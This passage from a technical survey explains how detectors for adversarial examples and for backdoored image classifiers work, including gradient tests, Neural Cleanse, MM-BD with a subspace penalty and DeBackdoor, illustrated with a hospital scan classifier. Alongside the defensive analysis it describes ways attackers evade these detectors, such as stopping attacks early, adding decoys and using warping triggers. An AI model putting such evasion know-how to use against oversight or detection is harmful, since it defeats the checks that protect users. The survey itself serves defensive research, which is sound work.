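| ResNet-152 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 76.3% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 2.6% | 10.2% | 55.5% | 84.7% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

The support vector machines were trained only on BIM, but they also detected the other four attacks, though usually less well. For Swin Transformer, the detection rate under BIM rose from 4.1 per cent at 2/255 to 97.9 per cent at 16/255. Under AutoAttack it reached only 68.4 per cent at 16/255.

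The strong results at 16/255 are less useful than they look, because the attacker chooses ε. At 2/255, the attacks already cut ResNet-152's accuracy to zero and Swin Transformer's to 1.7 per cent, so an attacker has little reason to make larger changes to an ImageNet picture. The test can barely detect attacks of that size. On CIFAR-10, the attacks needed somewhat larger changes, but at 4/255 they cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 5.3 per cent and the test still caught none of them. The rates for unknown strength come from an even mix of the four sizes, which a real attacker would probably not use.

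Zhou and Patel compared their gradient test with one that Kherchouche and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The 2020 test ignores the network's gradients and computes 18 *natural-scene statistics*, numbers that capture regularities in ordinary photographs which an attack may disturb. Trained on the same 50 clean and 50 attacked pictures, it caught only about 1.5 per cent of attacks of unknown strength on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the two tests were much closer. The statistics caught about 36 per cent of attacks on Swin Transformer, compared with 40 per cent for the gradient test. On ResNet-152 they caught about 35 per cent, compared with 25, at a slightly higher false-positive rate. The statistics were also better at finding weak attacks. Under BIM at 4/255 on ResNet-152, they caught 19.1 per cent and the gradient test caught 4.7. At 16/255, they caught 47.2 per cent and the gradient test caught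 91.6. Gradients are therefore the better evidence for strong attacks, but not for the weak ones that an attacker would prefer.

Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 scans are attacked, with the same mix of attacks and strengths as in the experiment, and the test works as well as it did on Swin Transformer. It would catch about 40 of the attacked scans and miss about 60. It would also flag 2 per cent of the 9,900 clean scans, which is 198, so about one in six of the 238 alarms would be genuine.

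The examiner could not even tell from the number of alarms whether an attack had taken place. If the true false-positive rate were 2.4 per cent instead of 2.0, 10,000 clean scans would produce about 240 alarms instead of 200, and 50 reference scans are too few to distinguish the two rates.

### What an alarm says about the attacker

The trace appears reliably only if the examiner's six steps match the original attack. Zhou and Patel list five conditions:

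- The attacker took many small steps.
- The attacker used the gradients of this model, not estimates or those of another model.
- The attacker limited the change in the same way as the examiner, by default pixel by pixel.
- The attacker increased the same measure of error.
- The label that the examiner pushes away from is related to the one the attacker pushed away from.

To check the first four, they changed the attack but kept the test the same. The next table gives detection rates at unknown strength, with ordinary BIM in the first row for comparison.

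| Attack | What differs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Nothing | 30.9% | 30.6% | 49.1% |
| FGSM | One step | 3.4% | 18.6% | 27.1% |
| NES | Gradients estimated from queries | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| BIM, L2 version | Limit on the picture's overall change, not on each pixel | 49.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| BIM with the "DLR" loss | Measure of error | 2.1% | 18.9% | 27.5% |
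| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Limit and measure of error | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Every mismatch lowered the detection rate, often to about the false-positive rate, except in the L2 result for ResNet-18. Zhou and Patel attribute this exception to CIFAR-10's small images. They checked the fifth condition by changing the label in the test. The trace was clearest when the examiner pushed away from the lowest-ranked class, weaker with a random class, and weakest with the top-ranked class.

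This narrowness can help an investigation. A genuine alarm suggests that the attacker could compute the model's gradients, and so probably had a copy of its weights, because attacks that used gradients from a different network or relied only on queries rarely set off the test. The hospital would then want to know who had access to the model file. An alarm also gives some evidence of how the attacker measured error and what kind of limit they placed on the changes.

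If an attack pushed the true class into last place in the model's ranking, the examiner can recover the correct label by choosing the lowest-ranked class. When Zhou and Patel replaced the predictions for flagged pictures this way, accuracy under attack rose from 0.4 to 36.7 per cent for Swin Transformer and from 9.1 to 29.9 per cent for ResNet-18. It stayed near zero for ResNet-152 because the attacks pushed the true class down without making it last.

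These inferences depend on the alarm being correct, and in the example of 10,000 scans, five of every six alarms were false. Zhou and Patel also used the test to tell whether each of 14 sets of adversarial examples came from this family of attacks or from another. It was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. But nine of the 14 sets came from other attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

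### Where the test fails

Attackers can avoid the test without knowing much about it. The test almost never detects Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is public and well known. Attackers can also evade it by stopping an iterative attack early. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the detection rate was 79.2 per cent after 100 BIM steps, 33.1 per cent after ten and 7.1 per cent after five. The shorter attacks still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.2 per cent after ten steps and 3.7 per cent after five.

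Removing the trace directly is harder. An attacker who also tries to keep the gradients dissimilar needs second derivatives, and Zhou and Patel estimate that this would take 4.1 hours for each CIFAR-10 picture. This is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the attacker computes every second derivative in full. Standard software can calculate just the combinations an attack needs in roughly the time it takes to compute a few extra gradients. Zhou and Patel also tried two attacks that had defeated similar detectors, and the detection rate at unknown strength fell only a little, to between 23 and 43 per cent. They note that switching to another family of attacks is much simpler.

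The test also stops working on networks hardened by *adversarial training*, which means including adversarial examples in the training data. Such networks are already very linear around clean pictures. When Zhou and Patel compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two hardened versions, clean and attacked pictures were almost impossible to separate in the hardened ones.

Hardening and detection ought to complement each other, because hardening works best against small changes and detectors find large ones more easily. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) combined a hardened network with a filter borrowed from the search for messages hidden in images. The filter predicts each pixel from its neighbours and measures the error. On handwritten digits, the combination kept accuracy at 96 per cent or more for every ε they tried. But handwritten digits are unusually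 easy, and Zhou and Patel left them out of their experiments because conclusions about them may not hold even for CIFAR-10.

Finally, the test takes more computation when a model has more classes, because it needs a gradient for every class at each of the seven pictures. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that means 7,000 backward passes for one suspect picture. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the gradients for one of the seven pictures took 0.187 seconds on the graphics card Zhou and Patel used, so testing 10,000 suspect pictures would take about 3.6 hours. If the hospital's classifier has only two classes, "suspicious" and "normal", each scan needs just 14 backward passes. With two classes, the lowest-ranked class is also bound to be the true one after a successful attack, but Zhou and Patel did not try the test on a two-class model.

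### Detectors since 2022

Many newer detectors have much higher detection rates, but most need far more data. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, averaged the activity of small random groups of neurons and looked for groups whose averages differ between clean and attacked pictures. On ImageNet, with ε at 0.01 (about 2.6/255), they caught 93.6 to 99.9 per cent of attacks at false-positive rates of 1 to 5 per cent. Zhou and Patel's test is nearly useless at that strength. But they used 400 clean and 400 attacked pictures per class. A variant that learns from clean pictures alone was only slightly worse. For a two-class model, it would need 800 clean scans, which the examiner in this case does not have but a large hospital could probably collect.

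*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) also builds its detector without attacked samples. It trains small add-on networks to reconstruct a classifier's intermediate layers from its final one, on the theory that an attack causes a sudden jump at a few layers that the add-ons cannot reproduce. A second score measures how much the output changes when the input is slightly transformed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combined detector caught 99.3 per cent of PGD attacks and 90.5 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The method used 40,000 clean pictures to fit the add-ons and another 10,000 to scale the scores and set the threshold. With 2,500 pictures for setting the threshold, the false-positive rate varied by about 0.25 percentage points between random selections, and with 100 it varied by 2 points.

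*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector trained for one network to work on another with a different design. On average, the adapted detectors beat new ones trained from scratch, but the advantage was clearest when there was plenty of data for the new network. With very little data, training from scratch did about as well. The method also requires an old classifier with the same classes as the new one, which a hospital buying its first model would not have.

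Another way to economise is to test many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of suspect pictures with a set of clean ones, measuring how widely each group's internal features spread out and how they respond to random noise. To set the threshold, it repeatedly pools the two groups, splits them at random and measures how large a difference arises by chance. With batches of only ten pictures, the test detected attacks at 4/255 nearly every time. An alarm does not identify which pictures were attacked, and a harmless change, such as a new scanner, can also trigger one. The paper also tested mixed batches in which as few as a fifth of the pictures were attacked. In the hospital's example, the share is one in a hundred, so the examiner would do better to test batches that are already suspicious for another reason, such as all the scans from one workstation.

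*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an improvement with comparable data. Its detector uses 200 clean pictures and no access to the classifier. Instead of the classifier's gradients, it uses CLIP, a public model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector compares each picture with ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten scores into one, weighting them by how they vary together across the clean pictures.

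Krakover and colleagues tested it with four classifiers on small ImageNet pictures at an attack strength of 8/255. The AUROC was 0.95 to nearly 1 for PGD, 0.94 to 0.98 for Square, an attack that uses only queries and that Zhou and Patel's test misses, and 0.63 to 0.86 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The team did not report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so these results can be compared with Zhou and Patel's only roughly. If the scores of clean and attacked pictures followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean catching about 80 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, and an AUROC of 0.78 about 17 per cent. Zhou and Patel's averages at the same attack strength ran from 13 to 55 per cent, even with the strength known in advance.

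The CLIP detector is probably better against the attacks that both methods can find, and it covers more kinds. It is also fast, taking about 9 milliseconds per picture on a newer graphics card. But Krakover and colleagues chose its ten phrases by hand, based on how well they performed on a validation set, and one that seemed just as suitable, "A noisy image", was useless. Someone would therefore have to recheck the phrases for chest scans, which look little like the pictures in the experiments. The reported results also don't cover attacks weaker than 8/255, where Zhou and Patel's test fails.

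More data does not protect a detector from an attacker who knows how it works. When Yun and colleagues attacked their own detector and classifier together at 8/255, the pair correctly classified or flagged only 21 to 23 per cent of the attacked pictures. Fisher and colleagues propose choosing the groups of neurons at random for each input, so that an attacker cannot prepare against a fixed detector, but the attacks in their experiments were not designed to evade the detector. In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network on half of CIFAR-10's training pictures specifically to withstand informed attackers. With a threshold set for 5 per cent false positives, it caught 39 per cent of PGD attacks at 8/255. It caught 2.7 per cent of attacks made with a version of Carlini and Wagner's method, which was lower than its false positive rate.

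## Searching for a hidden trigger with open weights and a few samples

An examiner with the weights can check whether the classifier itself has a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Because the examiner doesn't initially know what the trigger looks like or which class it leads to, the standard approach is to treat each class in turn as the possible target. For each one, the examiner uses gradients to compute one change, as small as possible, that makes the model assign all the reference samples to that class. In a clean model, the change usually has to be fairly large because it must override the features that identify each sign, such as a stop sign or a warning sign. In a model that has learned to treat a yellow square as meaning "speed limit", adding that square is enough to change the classification.

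### The smallest patch for each class

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test that researchers still build on. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. Stamping the candidate on a picture x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between mix the two. For a possible target class t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

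Σ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the reference samples. f(x′) is the model's output for a stamped picture, and ℓ is the error, which is large when the model gives class t a low probability. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the candidate covers. The weight λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The team varied λ during the search so that the model still put more than 99 per cent of the pictures in class t.

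The model's weights stay fixed during the search. The attacks in the last section use gradients in much the same way, but they compute a new change for each picture, whereas this search has to find one change that works on all of them. If class t has a trigger, the search should not need a mask larger than that trigger. For a sticker of four by four pixels, the mask size should be 16 or less.

A working patch alone is not evidence of a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to clean and backdoored versions of CLIP, the public model that matches pictures with text. In both versions, the patches Neural Cleanse found worked more than 99 per cent of the time on average, whether or not the class was a backdoor target. The test therefore depends on the size of the mask.

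### How small is suspicious

Neural Cleanse judges each mask by comparing it with those of the other classes. Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 91, 99, 108 and 24. The median is 98. The distances from 98 are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 7, 1, 10 and 74, and their median, called the *median absolute deviation* or MAD, is 7. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 10.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The score of each class is

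score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The class with a mask size of 24 scores 74 / 10.4 = 7.1. The rule flags a class if it scores above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the examiner would report a backdoor with this class as the target. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would give the class a score of only 2.9, because its small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

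The team tried the rule on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs or faces. Every backdoored model had a class that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. In the four models with a white square as the trigger, the recovered patch was in the same place as the square. For traffic signs, its mask size was 14.7, compared with 16 for the original. The other two models came from researchers who designed their triggers to excite particular neurons. The patches recovered from these models were in a different part of the picture and were six to eleven times smaller than the real triggers, so an examiner should not expect to recognise the attacker's trigger in the result.

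These experiments used far more samples than the hospital's examiner has. The team searched with the full training sets, then repeated the search with half of each test set and got the same verdicts. The smallest half contained 325 pictures of 65 people, or about five per person.

A threshold of 2 can also easily flag clean classes when a model has many classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, 2.3 per cent would fall that far below the middle. About one in five clean ten-class models would then have at least one flagged class, as would nearly two in three clean models with 43 classes. Real mask sizes don't follow the curve exactly, but false alarms do occur. In a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 classes besides the true target.

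### Where the outlier rule fails

The rule depends on most classes being clean. Suppose the classes with masks of 91, 99 and 108 in the example are also targets, and their masks shrink to 22, 26 and 28. The four targets still score between 2.7 and 2.9. If the class with a mask of 105 becomes a target too and its mask shrinks to 30, half the classes are targets. The median then drops to 59, midway between the two groups, the scaled deviation rises to 53, and every class scores below 1.

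Real mask sizes are more scattered than these, and in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments on traffic signs the rule became unreliable sooner, once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The search itself still worked, and every target had a smaller mask than every clean class, so a person looking at the sizes might have noticed the two groups. If every class is a target, no clean class remains for comparison, and *MM-BD* (2022) calls outlier detection "ill-posed" in that case.

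Later methods avoid this problem in two ways. *UMD* (2023) sets aside the pairs of classes that look most like a backdoor, then computes the median and MAD from the rest. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) scores each class separately by how often a change computed for one picture also works on another, and raises an alarm if any class scores above one half. With one to three clean pictures per class, this method separated nine backdoored models with up to three targets each from clean ones.

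A fixed threshold matters to the hospital because its classifier may have only two classes, "suspicious" and "normal", and the outlier rule cannot flag either one. Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so both classes score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. A model with masks of 5 and 500 would therefore pass the outlier rule.

Large triggers cause a different failure. With the original ten sizes, the rule flags only masks smaller than about 77. If the smallest patch that works has a size of 80, the target class scores 1.7 and passes. In the traffic-sign model, which used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, white squares larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the picture, went undetected. The limit varies by model. With 1,283 faces, the method found triggers covering up to 39 per cent of the picture, because the clean classes needed larger masks too. People would notice a sticker of that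 size, but they might not notice a colour filter or slight warping. These affect the whole picture, so a small patch describes them badly.

The basic search also looks for a trigger that works on every class. To find a source-specific backdoor, the examiner has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. With 43 sign classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. The Neural Cleanse team tried this on one handwritten-digit model and found the backdoor. PT-RED, from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), always searches by pairs and looks for a faint pattern, rather than a patch, added to the picture.

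Searching takes time even without the pairs. The Neural Cleanse team needed about 15 seconds per class for the model with 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report more than 55 hours for a model with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found that running every search briefly and finishing only the most promising ones to save time can discard the true target, whose mask sometimes starts out larger than the others. Their method, K-Arm, instead switches between classes during the search, usually picking one whose mask is already small or shrinking quickly, and sometimes picking one at random. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on IARPA's programme for backdoor detection, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with older searches.

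### Two routes to the same class

A separate team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), designed a detector for examiners with as little as one sample per class. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, they kept the mask and pattern but stopped using the size of the mask as evidence. (They also built a version that needs no data.) For each class k, the detector computes two kinds of change:

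- A *universal perturbation* is one mask and pattern for the whole reference set. It has to change the label of every sample outside class k, to any other label, and leave the samples in class k as they are.
- A *per-image perturbation* is a mask and pattern for a single sample outside class k. It has to move that sample to class k.

If class k is the target of a backdoor, its trigger is a universal perturbation that changes the label of pictures from every other class to k and has no effect on pictures already in k. The easiest way to move a single picture to class k probably exploits the same shortcut in the network. The universal perturbation and the single-picture change should then cause similar internal responses, whereas a clean model has no shortcut for them to share.

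The formulas are easier to read with the idea of a class's *lead*, written g, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. In the earlier example, with logits of 5 for stop, 2 for speed limit and 1 for warning, "stop" has a lead of 3 and "speed limit" has a lead of −3. The universal perturbation minimises

Σ max(g_y(x′), −τ) + Σ max(−g_k(x′), −τ) + λ‖m‖₁

where the first sum covers samples outside class k, with y as the label the model originally gave each one, and the second covers samples in class k. Minimising the first sum takes away the original label's lead, and minimising the second preserves the lead of class k. The constant τ stops the search from gaining anything by pushing a lead further than necessary. The per-image perturbation for one sample minimises

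max(−g_k(x′), −τ) + λ‖m‖₁

The detector then feeds both altered versions of sample i into the model and records r, the internal features just before the network's final classifying part. It compares them by cosine similarity:

vᵢ = cos(r(xᵢ with the universal perturbation), r(xᵢ with its per-image perturbation))

The score of class k is the median of these similarities over the samples. The team also tried the 25th and 75th percentiles. If any class scores at or above a threshold T, the detector reports a backdoor targeting that class.

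The team trained 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks of three designs to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, German traffic signs or pictures from nine ImageNet classes. The detector had five reference samples per class, or two for the traffic signs. Its AUROC was 0.99 or 1 on every dataset. With T set to 0.7, the detector caught 82 of the 85 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one clean network. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse caught 48 and wrongly flagged 31.

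An examiner with a single model cannot know that 0.7 is a good threshold. When the team set the threshold with the MAD rule instead, the detector caught 74 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 18 clean ones, more than a fifth of the clean models. That is still better than Neural Cleanse.

Using fewer samples had surprisingly little effect. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.96 with one sample per class, 0.98 with two and 1 with five. The strength of the backdoor mattered more. The AUROC was 0.95 for triggers that worked 82 per cent of the time, and 0.82 for those that worked only 30 per cent of the time.

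The detector did much worse when Shen and colleagues tested it on models from the TrojAI competition. Its AUROC was 0.86 in the first round and between 0.61 and 0.64 in the next three. According to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), the first-round models had five classes and triggers that worked on all of them. Models in the second and third rounds had between 5 and 25 classes, and some triggers worked on only one or two. The detector relies on a single shortcut changing the label of every sample outside the target class, and these source-specific triggers don't do that.

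Shen and colleagues also blame false alarms, which arise when two classes look so alike that a small natural feature can turn one into the other. Their own detector, which they had tuned on some of the TrojAI models, reached 0.89 to 0.91 in the later rounds. The data-limited detector was also slow, taking more than seven hours per model in those rounds, compared with less than six minutes for the best version of K-Arm.

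### Discounting a class's ordinary features

A class may need only a small mask because it has a trigger or because it is easy to imitate. If the stop sign is the only red octagon among the classes, a few well-placed red edges may be enough to make the model predict "stop". An easily imitated class like this causes a false alarm in a clean model, and in a backdoored model it can hide the real target, whose mask no longer looks unusually small.

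Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) propose a remedy in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They point out that the target class's score comes partly from the trigger and partly from the class's ordinary features, while every other class's score comes only from its ordinary features. If the search cannot use ordinary features, it should find little in a clean class but still find the trigger in the target class.

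A simple model with two internal features shows the effect. One feature represents a class's ordinary appearance, the other represents the trigger, and each logit is a weighted sum of the two. A clean but distinctive class has a weight of 10 on the ordinary feature and 0 on the trigger feature, while the target class has weights of 6 and 3. Among all feature values whose vector has length 1, the highest possible logit is 10 for the clean class and √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7, for the target, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search has to keep the ordinary feature at zero, the highest logits are 0 for the clean class and 3 for the target.

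In a real network, the examiner first has to find out which features are ordinary, and this is what the clean samples are for. Let S(x) be the internal features of picture x, which Yang and colleagues take from the last convolutional layer, and let h be the rest of the network. For each class k, they learn a mask v with a value from 0 to 1 for every internal feature (not for every pixel, as in Neural Cleanse). The mask minimises

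Σ [ℓ(k, h(v · S(x))) − ℓ(k, h((1 − v) · S(x)))]

over the clean samples of class k. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to recognise the class, and the features it removes should not. During the search for a trigger, a penalty then discourages any candidate whose internal features resemble the ordinary ones:

C(z) = average over clean x in class k of max(0, cos(S(z), v · S(x)))

Here z is the input the search is testing, such as a picture with a candidate patch on it. The search minimises its usual objective plus λ · C(z), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Only the objective changes, so researchers can add the penalty to many existing detectors.

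Yang and colleagues added it to several, including Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, which normally uses no samples and looks for inputs that give one class an extreme lead. They used ten clean samples per class for both. To make the test difficult, they poisoned only enough of the training data for the attack to succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of 50 trials (ten models, each tested five times). A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target class. "Decoys" are training pictures that carry the trigger but have the correct label, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger on other classes.

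| Model | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with penalty | MM-BD | MM-BD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 28 | 30 | 14 | 4 |
| Patch that works on all classes | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Patch, one source class | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| Patch, one source class, with decoys | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| Warping that works on all classes | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Warping, one source class | 0 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
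| Reduced colours, one source class | 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 |

MM-BD with the penalty is the best of the four overall, with the fewest false alarms and large gains on source-specific backdoors. Neural Cleanse also detects more with the penalty, but it still raises too many false alarms. On 40 classes of small ImageNet pictures, it flagged 90 per cent of clean models without the penalty and 72 per cent with it, so its detections there are little evidence of a backdoor. MM-BD with the penalty flagged 12 per cent of clean models.

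The decoys matter because many backdoors meant to be source-specific also work on other classes. In the patch experiment without decoys, the trigger made the network classify 54 per cent of pictures from other classes as the target class. With decoys, this fell to 25 per cent. Tripling the number of decoys lowered it to 12 per cent, and MM-BD with the penalty then found the backdoor in only 46 per cent of trials. Tests without decoys therefore overstate how well detectors would perform against an attacker who uses them.

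The share of training data that is poisoned also has a large effect on detection. Neural Cleanse poisoned 10 to 20 per cent of the training data, and Wang and colleagues mostly 10 to 12 per cent. Yang and colleagues poisoned as little as 0.1 per cent. For a reduced-colour trigger that worked on all classes, increasing the share from 1 to 10 per cent raised the detection rate of MM-BD with the penalty from 36 to 88 per cent. The hypothetical insider who adds 250 doctored images to a million would poison 0.025 per cent.

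Yang and colleagues also varied the number of clean samples for MM-BD with the penalty:

| Clean samples per class | False alarms | Patch detected | Patch with decoys detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 84% | 44% |
| 5 | 8% | 96% | 68% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | 70% |
| 50 | 6% | 98% | 66% |
| 100 | 0% | 96% | 72% |

Five samples per class gave most of the benefit. With only one, the false-alarm rate was about twice that of plain MM-BD, which uses no samples and has a rate of 14 per cent. This is presumably because a single picture is a poor guide to what a class usually looks like. Mislabelled samples did less harm. When 30 per cent of the samples were mislabelled, the detector still found the patch in 90 per cent of trials. Blurring the samples or shifting their colours made almost no difference, but a different scanner and a different population of patients would change the images much more.

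An attacker who knows about the penalty could try to build the trigger from the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", and MM-BD with the penalty still detected at least 90 per cent of these backdoors. It detected 40 per cent of backdoors from an attack that trains the network to give triggered and clean pictures similar internal features, while plain MM-BD detected none. It was also weaker on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, where it detected 78 per cent of patch backdoors without decoys and 20 per cent with them. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models.

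### Choosing a search for a few dozen samples

The table compares the three approaches, using MM-BD with the penalty to represent Class Subspace Orthogonalization.

| | Neural Cleanse | Data-limited detector of Wang and colleagues | MM-BD with Class Subspace Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples used | 325 or more in the original tests, 10 per class in later ones | 1 to 5 per class | 1 to 100 per class, usually 10 |
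| Backdoors it suits | Small patches that work on all classes | Patches and watermarks that work on all classes | Patches and faint patterns, including source-specific ones |
| Computation | One search per class, or one per pair of classes for source-specific backdoors | One search per class, plus one for each sample and each class it could move to | One search per class, plus learning one feature mask per class |
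| Known failures | Large triggers, many targets, distinctive clean classes | Weak backdoors, the later TrojAI models | Source-specific warping, decoys, hidden internal features |

The data-limited detector needs much more computation as the number of classes grows. With two samples for each of 43 traffic signs, it needs 43 universal perturbations and 3,612 per-image ones, although a graphics card can compute many at once. For a two-class model and 40 scans, it needs only two universal perturbations and 40 per-image ones, so time would not be an obstacle for the hospital.

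The hospital's model has only two classes, too few to compare with one another, so Neural Cleanse's outlier rule cannot flag it. That leaves detectors with a fixed threshold, such as the 2022 method, which flags any class scoring above one half. The data-limited detector also uses a fixed threshold, but its value of 0.7 comes from models with at least nine classes and may not suit a model with two.

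Searching also uses up samples that the examiner needs for confirmation. In the earlier example with eight suspicious scans, a search that used four would leave only four. Even if the attack succeeded on all four, the lower bound on its success rate would be only 47 per cent.

The lowest sample counts come mostly from small image benchmarks and are easy to misread. One sample per class on CIFAR-10 means ten pictures, so the search for each target can use nine, each from a different class. In a two-class model, one sample per class leaves a single picture to search with, and the result could easily be an ordinary adversarial example. Picture size also matters, because a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which gives the search many more ways to find a patch that works only on the samples it used. None of the three teams tested medical images,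 so an examiner with chest scans should plan on needing more samples than the benchmarks required.

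## Searching for a trigger when the model can only be queried

If the vendor ships the classifier as a sealed program, the examiner has no access to gradients and must search for a trigger by trial and error. Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for this situation. The vendor supplies one executable model and a few clean samples, and the examiner has no other models to compare it with. The examiner can run the model on any picture and read a score for every class.

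With no backdoored models to learn from, the examiner starts from a description of what a trigger might look like. The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a family of triggers, such as patches, and a possible target class.
2. Pick a random trigger from the family.
3. Make a small random change to it.
4. Put the old and new versions on the clean samples, run the model and score both.
5. Keep the new version if it scores higher, and occasionally even if it scores lower.
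6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, typically 10,000 times, then start again with the next target class.
7. Flag the model if the final trigger for any class scores above 95 per cent.

### Families of triggers

A family is a way of altering pictures, and each trigger in it is one choice of settings. For a patch, the settings are its position, size, shape and colours, so a small change might recolour one pixel or move the patch sideways. A blend adds a faint pattern to the whole picture, and its settings are a colour and a strength for every pixel. A filter changes the picture's colours, for example to a negative or to the tones of an old photograph.

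To warp a picture, the attacker lays a coarse grid of k by k points over it and shifts each point a little horizontally and vertically, and software bends the rest of the picture smoothly to fit. The attack that Popovic and colleagues studied uses grids of three to six points a side, so a trigger consists of only 18 to 72 shifts. The search is for the grid, which stays the same even though the warp alters every picture differently.

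### Scoring a candidate

The obvious score is the attack success rate, but it gives the search very little guidance. With 32 samples it can only move in steps of about three percentage points, and most small changes to a trigger do not flip any label. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, based on the target class's lead g over its closest rival:

smoothed rate = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · g(x′)))

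The sum runs over b clean samples, and x′ is a sample with the candidate trigger applied. Each sample counts for more than 0.5 if the target class is ahead and less if it is behind. When λ is very large, each sample counts as almost exactly 0 or 1, and the formula gives the ordinary attack success rate. When λ is zero, every candidate scores 0.5. Setting λ to 0.6 worked best in the experiments.

The paper defines the lead as a difference between probabilities. With λ at 0.6, this would limit the formula to values between 0.35 and 0.65, but the reported scores go up to 0.999. The example below uses logits, which have a wider range.

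Suppose the examiner has four pictures and is looking for a patch that makes the traffic-sign model output "speed limit". The search changes one pixel of the patch from grey to yellow.

| Picture | Lead of "speed limit" before | Counts as | Lead after | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign A | −4 | 0.08 | −3 | 0.14 |
| Stop sign B | −2 | 0.23 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Warning sign A | −1 | 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.43 |
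| Warning sign B | 1 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Average | | 0.33 | | 0.42 |

The model classifies one picture in four as a speed limit sign with or without the yellow pixel, so the attack success rate stays at 25 per cent. But the smoothed rate rises from 0.33 to 0.42 with the pixel, so the search keeps it.

The smoothed rate can also understate how well a trigger works. If a patch gave "speed limit" a lead of 1 on every picture, it would succeed every time but score only 0.65. An examiner should therefore also count the flipped labels before rejecting a candidate.

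### Why the search sometimes goes backwards

A search that only accepts improvements can get stuck. For example, a patch in the wrong corner may already have the best colours for that corner, so every small change makes it worse, even though a different patch in the opposite corner would work on every picture.

*Simulated annealing*, the procedure DeBackdoor uses, avoids this by accepting some changes for the worse. In its standard form, it accepts a drop of d in the score with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For a drop of 0.05, the probability is 61 per cent when T is 0.1 and 0.7 per cent when T is 0.01. The search therefore wanders widely at first and later accepts almost nothing but improvements. DeBackdoor sets the temperature at step k of s to

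T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where ε controls how quickly it falls. At the last step it is zero.

Popovic and colleagues found that detection got much worse when they made λ large, which is good evidence that smoothing helps. The evidence that the backward moves help is less direct. They credit these moves with part of their method's advantage over others, but their experiments varying the search's settings did not include a version without them.

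### Results on 5,400 models

The first test used 2,000 clean and backdoored models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or German traffic signs, and the backdoors used patches or blends. The attackers had made the backdoored models by adjusting clean ones, and designed them to look statistically the same as the clean ones.

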